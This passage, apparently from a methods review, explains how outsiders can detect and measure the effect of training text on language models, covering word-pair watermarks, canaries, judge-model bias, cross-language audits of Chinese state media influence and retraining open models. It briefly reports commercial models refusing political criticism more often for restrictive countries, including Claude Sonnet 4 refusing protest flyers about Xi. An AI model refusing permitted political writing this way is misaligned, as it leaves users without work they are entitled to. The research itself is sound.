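Huang and colleagues also work from generated text but change much less of the original. They tested their method on 1,000 questions from each of three sets of exam questions. Marking takes three steps:

1. List the words by how many questions they occur in, and keep those ranked from 50th to 500th. These 450 or so words form about 100,000 possible pairs.
2. Draw 250 pairs at random. These pairs are the secret key.
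3. Find the questions that contain only one word of a key pair. A language model decides whether the missing word would fit, or whether the other word could go, without changing the meaning, and then makes the edit. Repeat this twice.

For example, "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The first round added about one word per question and removed about two, and the later rounds changed less. A judge model rated the meaning as unchanged in 93 to 96 per cent of the questions, so a careful publisher would still check every edit.

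To detect the mark, the researchers asked the suspect model 20,000 times to write a question. For each pair of words they calculated the correlation

**(*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of outputs that contain each word and *p*₁₂ is the share that contain both. If two words each occur in 10 per cent of the outputs, they should occur together in 1 per cent by chance, or 200 outputs. If they occur together in 260, the correlation is 0.003/0.09, or 0.033. The researchers subtracted the correlation in the original, unmarked questions and counted the pairs for which the difference was at least 0.03.

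Many pairs exceed this threshold for reasons unrelated to the mark. The question is whether the key pairs do so more often than the rest. Suppose that *K* of all *N* pairs exceed it, and *x* of the *d* pairs in the key. If the model never trained on the marked text, the key is just a random handful of pairs, and the number that exceed the threshold follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing balls from an urn without putting them back:

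**p = Σ C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *d* − *i*) / C(*N*, *d*), summed over every *i* from *x* upwards**

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 5 per cent of 100,000 pairs exceed the threshold, a key of 250 pairs should contain 12.5 of them on average. If it contains 25, p is about 0.00085. Nineteen would only just reach the usual 0.05 level. The pairs are not independent, because many share a word, but the formula requires only that the key was drawn at random and that nobody consulted it when setting the threshold.

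The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on each of the three question sets, using five keys. They detected the mark in 58 of the 60 runs at the 0.05 level. TRACE succeeded in 36, and an earlier method that counts green words in generated text succeeded in 10. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage TRACE, which its inventors had also found to give a weaker signal on multiple-choice questions than on questions with full written answers.

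Huang and colleagues diluted the mark by mixing one of the question sets with unmarked abstracts of research papers. When marked text made up 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. It was below 0.05 for three models at 1.6 per cent, and for only the two larger models at 0.7 per cent.

All these results concern fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. The researchers trained the models on the marked questions three times at the end of training, then asked them to write questions of the same kind. The Tarnbeck site's share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be about 14,000 times smaller than the smallest share tested. A commercial model asked to write about pumps would also draw on everything else it had learned about them.

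### Evidence from pretraining

Other marks have had some success in pretraining, though the conditions vary so much that the studies are hard to compare.

| Study | Model | Training text | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 176 billion parameters | 341 billion tokens | Random-looking codes already on the web | Reliable detection above about 90 occurrences |
| Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion tokens | Traps of 25 to 100 tokens | AUC of 0.75 for 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times |
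| Cui, Wei and colleagues | 160 million | 100 million tokens | Invented facts | Significant with 256 documents |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1 billion | 6.7 billion tokens of continued pretraining | Reworded test questions, each seen once | p between 0.0007 and 0.000007 |

BLOOM is the largest model discussed here. Wei and colleagues tested it using hashes already in its public training data. Hashes are long, random-looking codes that software computes from files. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on freshly generated ones. A few of the longest hashes were detectable after a dozen or so occurrences. Two others occurred often but gave a weak signal, because most of the repetitions were in a single document. A publisher should therefore spread a mark over many pages.

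Meeus and colleagues had less success with a much smaller model and a much larger corpus. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable. The trap that worked took up 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in their collection. Adding that much text would ruin a single web page, but a site with 5,000 articles could include the passage once in each. If a company's filters kept a fifth of the articles, the passage would still occur 1,000 times.

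Commercial models are probably large, which should help detection, but they also train on very large corpora, which should make it harder. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, marks stayed strong when the model and the corpus grew together, but only up to sixfold. Rastogi and colleagues come closest to a realistic share of the corpus, since each of their test sets made up less than 0.001 per cent of the tokens. That is still up to 20 times Tarnbeck's share, and they used continued pretraining, which gives the model little time to forget.

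Bordt and Pawelczyk compared several kinds of canary in one model, as part of their ten simultaneous experiments. The model memorised canaries made of rare tokens best, followed by strings written by a language model, and then random tokens. Including a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled its measured effect. Among canaries that occurred only once, a "Gaussian watermark" was the easiest to detect, ahead of a single rare token, while ordinary text gave no signal. But a web author can't use this watermark, because it is noise added to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and a web author can publish only words. For an outsider, a mark drawn from rare tokens should work better than one drawn from all tokens, if it passes the company's quality filters.

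All of these experiments used open models, and none tested whether a mark on a public website had reached a commercial model through training. The canary websites described earlier did reach ChatGPT and Claude, but very probably through search.

### A protocol for publishers

The Tarnbeck editor could proceed as follows.

1. **Preregister the test.** Before publishing, write down the set of possible marks, the prompts, the score and the significance level, and deposit the plan with a dated registry. Add a cryptographic hash of the key, which lets anyone confirm later that the key has not changed but does not reveal it.
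2. **Randomise the pages.** Sort the 5,000 articles into similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which article in each pair carries the mark. If the unmarked articles later turn up more often in filtered open corpora, the mark itself is probably causing filters to discard pages.
3. **Check what crawlers save.** Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding the string in the page's code, but a program that extracts only the visible text would drop it. A Common Crawl copy shows whether the mark is in the raw page, and a filtered corpus shows whether it survives cleaning.
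4. **Store the key and the unpublished marks offline.** A test that uses token probabilities sends the marks to the company, which might train on them later. The editor should therefore send published and unpublished marks equally often and reuse the same ones in every test. Any training on the queries would then affect all the marks alike. Word pairs and questions about invented facts avoid this problem, because the prompts do not contain the key.
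5. **Test each new release with search off.** Include an older model whose training ended before the articles appeared, since a detection there would reveal a mistake. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a level of 0.005 would be more sensible for ten releases.

### From detection to behaviour

A detected mark is good evidence that a model trained on the marked articles or copies of them, but not that it recommends Tarnbeck's pumps more often as a result. A very small p-value strengthens the evidence of training but does not measure any effect on the model's advice. Some of the hashes in BLOOM's training data were clearly detectable in tests of the model, for instance, but nobody would expect them to have changed the opinions it expresses. A model may also memorise a mark much more readily than the sentences around it,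 especially if the mark consists of rare tokens. A negative result does not rule out training either, because the model's developer may have stripped out the mark and trained on the rest of the page.

Word pairs and invented facts come closer to measuring influence, because the test detects a change in what the model writes and the random draw rules out other explanations. But that change is not interesting, and to study advice the publisher would have to randomise the advice. Tarnbeck could take 40 equally good pump parts, draw 20 by lot for its articles to recommend, and later compare how favourably a model describes the two groups. Any difference beyond what chance would produce would be an effect of the articles, and Tarnbeck could measure it on a closed model without retraining it. Few publishers would choose their recommendations by lot, and a researcher who does not control the site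 cannot run the experiment.

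## Comparing a closed model's answers where exposure differs

Most researchers cannot control what websites publish or retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it questions about subjects, or in languages, for which its training text probably differed. If a model's Chinese training text contained a lot of state media, for example, we would expect its answers in Chinese to be more favourable to the Chinese government than its answers in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in their fourth and fifth studies, and looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries in their sixth. Such a test needs a way to score the answers and a comparison in which little differs except exposure.

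### From an impression to a score

A researcher who suspects a chatbot of favouring Tarnbeck could ask it to rate the company from 1 to 5. Forced-choice answers are easy to score, but few farmers would ask for a rating, and a model that gives every company a 3 may still recommend Tarnbeck in ordinary advice. Open questions are closer to normal use, but somebody has to score the answers.

Raters can score each answer separately or pick the more favourable of two. Picking is usually easier and detects small differences, but it doesn't measure their size. If a model's Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable than its English ones, raters would pick the Chinese answers 100 per cent of the time.

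The questions should include both positive and negative wordings. A model that tends to say yes will appear biased for Tarnbeck if every question is like "Is Tarnbeck reliable?" and against it if every question is like "Is Tarnbeck overpriced?" Waight and colleagues' questions about political leaders included whether each was a good leader, a bad leader and a dictator.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Repeating a question reduces this noise, but adding new questions usually helps more. For *n* questions asked *m* times each,

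**standard error of the average score = √(*b*²/*n* + *w*²/(*nm*))**

where *b* is the standard deviation between questions and *w* the standard deviation between repeated answers to one question. Suppose *b* is 1 and *w* is 0.5. With 200 questions asked once, the standard error is 0.079. Asking each of them ten times lowers it only to 0.072, whereas asking 400 questions once lowers it to 0.056.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 225 of 1,000 questions in at least one language, and the Chinese answer wins 60 per cent of the other 775 comparisons. Counting every refusal as a loss for the Chinese answer would give 46.5 per cent, and counting each as a win would give 69 per cent. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how models discuss Iran in Persian, scores a refusal 0, an answer that follows the state's narrative 1,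 a balanced answer 2 and an answer that challenges the narrative 3. With a scale like this it is better to report the share of answers in each category, because in an average, a refusal would count as more loyal to the state than open agreement.

### Checking the judge

A judge model can rate thousands of answers quickly, but it has its own biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour an answer because of its position or length. The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and count the judge as undecided if it picks the answer shown first both times. Randomising the order also cancels the bias on average.

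A random sample of human ratings can correct much of the remaining error:

**corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample**

Suppose a judge prefers the Chinese answer in 80 per cent of 800 pairs. In a random sample of 200 of those pairs, the judge prefers it in 78 per cent and human raters in 70 per cent. The corrected rate is 80 + (70 − 78), or 72 per cent. Waight and colleagues used a more general version of this correction, with the majority vote of three research assistants as the human rating, and their results barely changed. Adding more judge models can't adequately replace human ratings, because the models may all make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people.

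Judges may also prefer text from their own developer's models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple measure:

**family preference = win rate that a judge gives its own family − average win rate that other judges give that family**

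One judge from the Qwen family scored −2.78 per cent, which means it rated its own family lower than the other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no family preference in its data, so family preference is common but not universal.

A judge model's preference for a particular model's style matters most when the two answers come from different developers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, for part of the scoring. When both answers come from one model, as in a comparison of its Chinese and English answers, this preference should affect both scores about equally. But a judge trained on the same state media as the model might still rate official phrases as neutral and so understate the difference. Repeating the ratings with another developer's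 judge is a sensible check.

### Finding a contrast

Outsiders have several contrasts to choose from, and in each one something other than exposure also differs.

| Contrast | Example | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Asking about Tarnbeck in English and in Portuguese, if the site is only in English | Other text in each language, translation, safety training |
| Topics | Tarnbeck and a rival with no friendly website | Fame, quality of the pumps |
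| Countries | Governments with and without control of the press | Wealth, region, public opinion |
| Releases | A model whose training ended before the site opened and its successor | Everything else the developer changed |
| Dates within one model | Events before and after its training cutoff | The events themselves |

Comparing models from different companies is a poor way to study training cutoffs because, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, the cutoff is then almost inseparable from the identity of the model. Comparing one model's answers on material from before and after its cutoff avoids this problem but still needs a control. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with papers published before and after its cutoff of March 2026. If the model had remembered the older papers, its ideas should have matched them better, but its citations matched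 the newer papers better. Human authors' citations did too, so the difference came from the papers.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) made a similar comparison with predictions about drug trials. After the models' cutoffs, the AUC for their predictions fell by 0.007, but it rose by 0.016 relative to a control based on trial history (95 per cent interval −0.024 to +0.056). There was no sign that the models had relied on memory. However, some cutoffs were approximate, and companies had announced some of the later trials before the cutoff. Either problem could hide a real drop.

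### Difference-in-differences

Economists call the general form of this comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose that one release's training ended before the Tarnbeck site opened and the next release's training ended afterwards. Let *T* be the average score for Tarnbeck, *C* the average for rival makers without such a site, and 1 and 2 the older and newer releases. Then

**estimated effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)**

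If Tarnbeck's score rises from 4.2 to 4.7 and the rivals' average rises from 4.3 to 4.6, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2.

This is correct only if Tarnbeck's score would also have risen by 0.3 without the articles, an assumption called parallel trends. Tarnbeck and its rivals can start from different scores, as long as everything else about the new release affected their scores equally.

If post-training makes the new model 0.3 points more positive about every company, the change cancels out, but other changes can easily violate the assumption. Suppose the developer trains the model to sound more neutral, which halves the distance of every score from 4, the middle of the scale. Even if the articles had no influence, Tarnbeck might fall from 5.0 to 4.5 and its rivals from 4.4 to 4.2. The formula would give −0.5 − (−0.2), or −0.3, as if the articles had damaged Tarnbeck's reputation. The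 developer might also have noticed the promotional site and taught the model to distrust it, which would affect only Tarnbeck.

Outsiders can't see these changes, but they can look for signs of them. They can apply the formula to two releases that both predate the site, where the result should be close to zero. They can also apply it to each rival in turn, as if that rival had the website. If Tarnbeck's rise is the largest among 20 comparable makers, a maker no different from the others would have had a one in 20 chance of showing the largest rise.

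The Tarnbeck articles may also change the model's answers about rival pump makers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 model trained on added documents with a matching model trained without them. Among arXiv preprints, average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 even for papers that were left out, and added papers gained 0.023 more than matched papers left out. If the Tarnbeck articles similarly made a model's answers about all pump makers more favourable, subtracting the change for rivals would remove part of the articles' effect.

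### Chinese and English answers about China

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues compared languages instead of releases. In November 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, 70 about China and 191 about other countries, and translated every answer into the other language. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, read each pair of answers in a single language, chosen at random, and picked the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. They were not told which answer came from which prompt. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance.

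On average, the assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent for questions about other countries. Each rate compares two languages, so subtracting one from the other gives a difference-in-differences of 22.5 points. To attribute those points to state media, we have to assume that without it the gap between languages would have been the same for China as for other countries.

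The 52.8 per cent average for other countries may also hide language differences that cancel out. The individual results formed two groups, with most assistants preferring the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions and the English-prompted one on others.

The researchers then used judge models to extend the test to 828 questions about China, North Korea, Russia, Germany, Britain and the United States. Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models' answers and GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers. On China, 144 questions gave these results:

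| Model | Date of audit | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2024 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 88.2% |

For Russia and North Korea, the rates ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 per cent. Waight and colleagues note that Chinese state media also defends other authoritarian governments, so these two countries are imperfect controls. Britain and the United States are better controls, and the researchers saw no clear preference in their case. This result also helps to rule out a tendency to say yes in Chinese, because four of the five yes-or-no questions about institutions were worded positively, such as whether they were trustworthy. A model with that tendency should have favoured British and American institutions too.

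### How many questions are enough

For a proportion *p* from *n* independent questions, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)**

With *p* = 0.753 and *n* = 70, the square root is 0.0515 and the interval is 0.753 ± 0.101, or about 65 to 85 per cent. The result is clearly above half, but its size is uncertain.

The formula treats each question as a single yes or no, but each question contributed the share of nine raters who chose the Chinese-prompted answer. That share varies less than a yes or no, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower. It would be wrong to count all 630 or so ratings as independent, which would give 72 to 79 per cent, because nine people's ratings of the same two answers reveal little about how the model would answer other questions. The 70 questions also came from only 18 templates with different names filled in, so they are less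 informative than 70 unrelated questions.

Before an audit, a researcher can work out how many questions it needs. To distinguish a true rate *p*₁ from *p*₀ with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level,

***n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²**

For 55 per cent against 50 per cent, this gives (0.980 + 0.418)²/0.0025, or about 780 independent questions, compared with 29 for 75 per cent against 50 per cent. An audit of Tarnbeck with 200 questions could therefore easily miss a small effect.

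The required number is larger if the questions overlap or each one produces several judgements. In *Model Audit*, a page on the project website that repeats the fourth study on newer models, standard errors that allow for this are about 30 per cent larger. An increase of that size would raise the required number by a factor of 1.3², from 780 to about 1,320.

### Questions from real users

Researchers' own questions may not resemble what users ask. For their fifth study, Waight and colleagues took 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from the Chinese sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2024 they ran the WildChat prompts through the same four models in Chinese and English, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. All four models again gave more favourable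 answers in Chinese.

The effect probably doesn't depend on blunt questions such as whether Xi is a dictator, but the result doesn't show how often users encounter it. The researchers estimate that 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In a hand-labelled sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A request for an essay may already contain official slogans, which would push the answers in both languages towards the government's position and could narrow the gap between them.

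### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so a country's own media should supply much of the training text in that language. In January and February 2025 they put about 134 questions per country to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

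In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed almost no difference, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. With 134 questions, the 95 per cent interval for one country is about ±8 points, so the trend across countries is more reliable than any single country's position.

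Several checks support the trend. It held when the researchers used other measures of media freedom and when they allowed for similarities among answers about the same country. GPT-4o rated the Claude models' answers much as Claude 3 Opus had. The researchers also replaced English with Spanish and Chinese, in case the English answers were causing the pattern. The results held except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

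The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders. The researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed, because for most countries half of them belonged to the opposition, and state media would probably make answers about opposition leaders less favourable.

The comparison between countries is still a correlation. The six freest countries are all Nordic or Baltic, and the six least free are India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The two groups also differ in wealth, history and how much their people write online. Both groups include small languages, such as Estonian and Turkmen, so a shortage of text alone is a less likely explanation, but the models probably handle Estonian better than Turkmen.

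### Newer models

*Model Audit* repeats the fourth study on the newer models from the phrase-completion tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, leaving out only Qwen3-Max. Six judges from several developers rated the answers in random order. In Chinese, every model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* repeats the sixth study, and countries with less press freedom again received more favourable answers in their own languages.

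In the original 2024 tests, the researchers sent refusals to the judge, but in the newer tests they dropped any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions in the cross-national test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so the two models' results are based on rather different sets of questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows what a comparison between languages can miss. Its Chinese-prompted answers about China won only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. If exposure raises favourability equally in both languages, the difference between them is zero. For *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore compared different models' answers in the same language and combined these results with the comparisons between languages. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a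 strength *s* such that

**odds that *i* beats *j* = *sᵢ*/*sⱼ***

A competitor with strength 4 should beat one with strength 1 in 80 per cent of comparisons. Each model counted as two competitors, one per language. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. One of the two judges was a DeepSeek model, but the judges were asked which answer favoured China, not which was better, so a preference for answers from its own model family is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

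### Four models on world leaders

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. (One passage of the article gives the OpenAI model as GPT-4o mini.) They collected the ratings between 3 and 5 March 2025. Sample sizes ranged from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral, depending on how many queries each interface could process in the three days.

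All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky favourably. They rated Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping unfavourably, except that DeepSeek was mostly positive about Xi. A simple home-country bias explains these results poorly. DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan above the other places on the list. Mistral, a French company's model, did not rate Macron more favourably than the other models did.

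Thousands of repetitions make the averages very precise for these questions, but not for other ways of asking. Comparing the companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in post-training as well as data. Chang and colleagues found evidence of both influences. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more highly in Chinese than in English, which suggests an effect of the training text. But when it rated Xi, its written reasoning referred to the need to avoid commentary on domestic policies, which looks more like the result of post-training or a standing instruction.

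### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues give two replies to the objection that Chinese speakers may simply write more warmly about China than English speakers do, whatever the state publishes. First, state-scripted news moved an open-weight model further than other Chinese text did. Second, if models merely absorbed people's fondness for their own country, they should be more favourable to Denmark when answering in Danish, but the sixth study found no such pattern for the freest countries.

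This makes patriotism alone an unlikely explanation, but public opinion may depend on press freedom. People may praise their government because they agree with it, because they believe the news or because criticism is dangerous. The researchers count censorship as part of state media control, so some of these possibilities fit their broad claim. But in each case a model could learn from the public's praise without learning from the state's own articles, and the commercial audits cannot show which of the two shaped its answers.

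Translation could also create a gap, for instance if translated English answers sound colder, so the researchers had the judge rate every pair twice, once in each language. For the sixth study, they also translated sample questions into each language and back, and left out languages that GPT-4o handled poorly. The language the judge read in made little difference for the GPT models, but for the Claude models the pattern was somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language.

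These checks address the wording of the answers, but the questions may also differ in meaning between languages. The Chinese word for "democracy" often appears in official phrases such as "people's democracy", so a model may apply a different standard to the Chinese question. Comparing simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, with the traditional script of Taiwan and Hong Kong reduces this problem, because the words are largely the same. Chang and colleagues found significant differences between the two scripts for both DeepSeek and GPT-4o. This supports the idea that the surrounding media affect the answers, though the differences could also reflect ordinary differences of opinion between Taiwanese and mainland writers.

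Safety training is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. A developer may train a model to be careful about criticising governments, and that training may work differently in each language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Meta's Oversight Board gave ten commercial models identical political requests about ten countries. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent in freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Trump. Some refusals by other models cited the countries' laws, which suggests that those refusals came from a cautious rule rather than from admiration learned from state media.

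Waight and colleagues partly rule out safety training as the cause of the language gap. In their experiment with the open-weight model, every version received the same English-language post-training, so differences in safety training cannot explain why the versions diverged. For the newer commercial models, they also excluded refusals. But a model can soften its criticism without refusing, and they acknowledge that companies could remove the gap through extensive fine-tuning, which suggests that post-training could also create or widen one. A direct test would compare each model's Chinese and English answers before and after post-training, but companies don't let outsiders query the earlier versions of their closed models.

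## Retraining an open model on changed data

When a closed model's answers differ across languages or releases, something other than exposure may have caused the difference. With an open model, a researcher can change the training text, train again and compare the two models. If the training is otherwise identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the changed text. The result depends on how the researcher changes the text, where training starts and what text the comparison model trains on instead.

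### Adding, removing or rewriting

Adding text is the simplest change. A researcher needs only the Tarnbeck articles and a model with open weights, and can ask the model the questions about farm equipment before and after training it on the articles. The main weakness is that the model's original corpus may be secret. If it already contained the articles, the experiment measures the effect of training on them again, which is probably smaller than the effect of training on them for the first time.

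Removing text comes closest to the definition of influence, but it works only with fully open models. Its main weakness is that copies of the text remain elsewhere in the corpus. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from an open corpus every site that blocks AI crawlers. The share of documents containing a 50-word sequence from *New York Times* articles fell from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. The remaining matches were often on other sites that had republished the newspaper's text. Researchers also have to replace the removed text, since a model trained on fewer tokens would differ in the amount of training as well as the content.

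Rewriting keeps the documents but changes one feature of them. A researcher could change "the most reliable pump on the market" to "a pump of average reliability" wherever it describes a Tarnbeck product. This isolates the praise better than removal does, but the researcher must find and edit every relevant passage. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, point out that changing a few tokens may have too little effect to measure. Removing whole documents is more likely to change the model's behaviour, but it also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

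### Where to start training

Training from scratch gives the cleanest comparison, because a researcher who removes the text keeps it out of the whole of training. It is also by far the most expensive option. A common rule of thumb is

**operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and an experiment needs at least two such models. Researchers outside the large companies can therefore usually apply this design only to small models.

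Researchers can use less computation by starting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. They repeat the next stretch of training twice, once on the original text and once on the changed text. To make this possible, the developer must have published the order of the training text and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software uses to size each update. The experiment is limited because it covers only one stretch of training. Earlier text may already have taught the model the same claims, and later text might have erased the difference between the two versions.

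Continued pretraining of a finished model takes even less compute and works on any open-weight model. But the new text comes last, and models tend to retain more of what they trained on recently. The new text is also more concentrated than it would be in a company's training run, where it would normally be mixed with trillions of other tokens.

| Starting point | Example | Parameters | Tokens per model | Approximate operations per model |
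|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Early checkpoint | Nadkarni and colleagues, smaller model | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Finished model | Waight and colleagues | 13 billion | up to 33 million | up to 3 × 10¹⁸ |

### Control text and post-training

A model that has trained on 5,000 extra articles differs from the original in more than its exposure to praise for Tarnbeck. It has had more training, and more of its text has been about pumps. To separate these effects, the researcher trains further copies of the model on other text. Suppose the favourability scores for Tarnbeck are as follows:

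| Added text | Score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | |
| Random web pages | 4.3 | 0.1, from extra training on anything |
| Neutral articles about pumps | 4.4 | 0.1, from the subject |
| Tarnbeck articles | 4.8 | 0.4, from what the articles say about Tarnbeck |

A comparison with the original model alone would put the effect at 0.6.

The neutral articles should match the Tarnbeck articles in topic, date and length. If the dates differ, only one group might mention a drought that made farmers keener on irrigation. Matching needs a large pool of candidates, and the researcher has to discard articles without a counterpart, so the remaining ones may not be typical. Close matching can also understate the site's influence if some of the "neutral" articles come from magazines that repeat Tarnbeck's advertising.

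Each version also needs post-training on the same examples with the same settings, which adds little to the cost. However, the result may depend on which examples are used, and a few thousand are a poor substitute for what a company uses.

### Continued pretraining on Chinese state media

For their third study, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese news. The model fits on a single graphics processor and can write coherent answers. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so its training data probably included little or no Chinese state media. This largely avoids the problem of retraining a model on text it was already trained on.

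The researchers started with about a million articles from 46 Chinese newspapers, of which earlier research had classed 5.6 per cent as scripted by the central government. They prepared three bodies of text:

- **Scripted news:** 41,517 of the scripted articles.
- **Unscripted news:** the same number of articles from the same newspapers, which are also under state control. Each matched a scripted article in broad topic, year and length.
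- **Web text:** random Chinese pages from CulturaX, matched in length, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

They trained a separate copy of the model on each set of articles, using 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saving a checkpoint every 6,400 examples. The examples outnumber the articles, so some must be repeats or parts of longer articles. The scripted and unscripted articles followed the same order of topics, years and lengths, so that differences in timing would not affect the comparison.

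To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix. The product of the thin matrices is then added to the large one. At rank 32, the setting the researchers chose, this means training 320,000 numbers for a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix instead of 25 million. The model can therefore change in fewer ways than if all its weights were trained. This restriction probably matters little here, because the main results were largely the same at rank 8, which restricts the changes further.

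Every checkpoint then received the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. The original model received it too and served as the baseline. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the baseline's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80 per cent of the time. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, fewer than the whole Tarnbeck site. Unscripted news and web text also made the model more favourable to China, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline and the model trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

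Training on the web text shows how much of the change comes from any additional Chinese text. The baseline had learned little Chinese, so further training might have changed its answers about China whatever the text was about. The unscripted news also controls for the subjects, period and style of Chinese newspapers. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, so something more specific to the scripted articles, such as their official wording, was probably responsible for the difference. The researchers also asked about five other countries, including Britain and Russia. Those answers changed much less, so the model had not simply become more positive about everything.

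However, the researchers matched articles only loosely by topic, using categories as broad as "business and finance" and "local politics", so a scripted report on a party congress might have been paired with an unscripted report on a county meeting. Part of the gap could come from how often the articles discuss national leaders. The experiment also lacked independent Chinese-language news about the same events, such as reports from Taiwan or Hong Kong. Because both the scripted and unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers, comparing them isolates the effect of scripting, not of state control as a whole. Comparing scripted news with web text captures more of the effect of state control, but the web pages were not matched on topic.

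The effect of scripted news was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in English. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. This supports the assumption behind the commercial audits that state media would affect a model's Chinese answers more than its English ones.

Scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of comparing it with the baseline's. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same settings on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. Scripted news again made the answers about China more favourable, and the effect again spread to other languages, so the finding is not specific to Llama 2.

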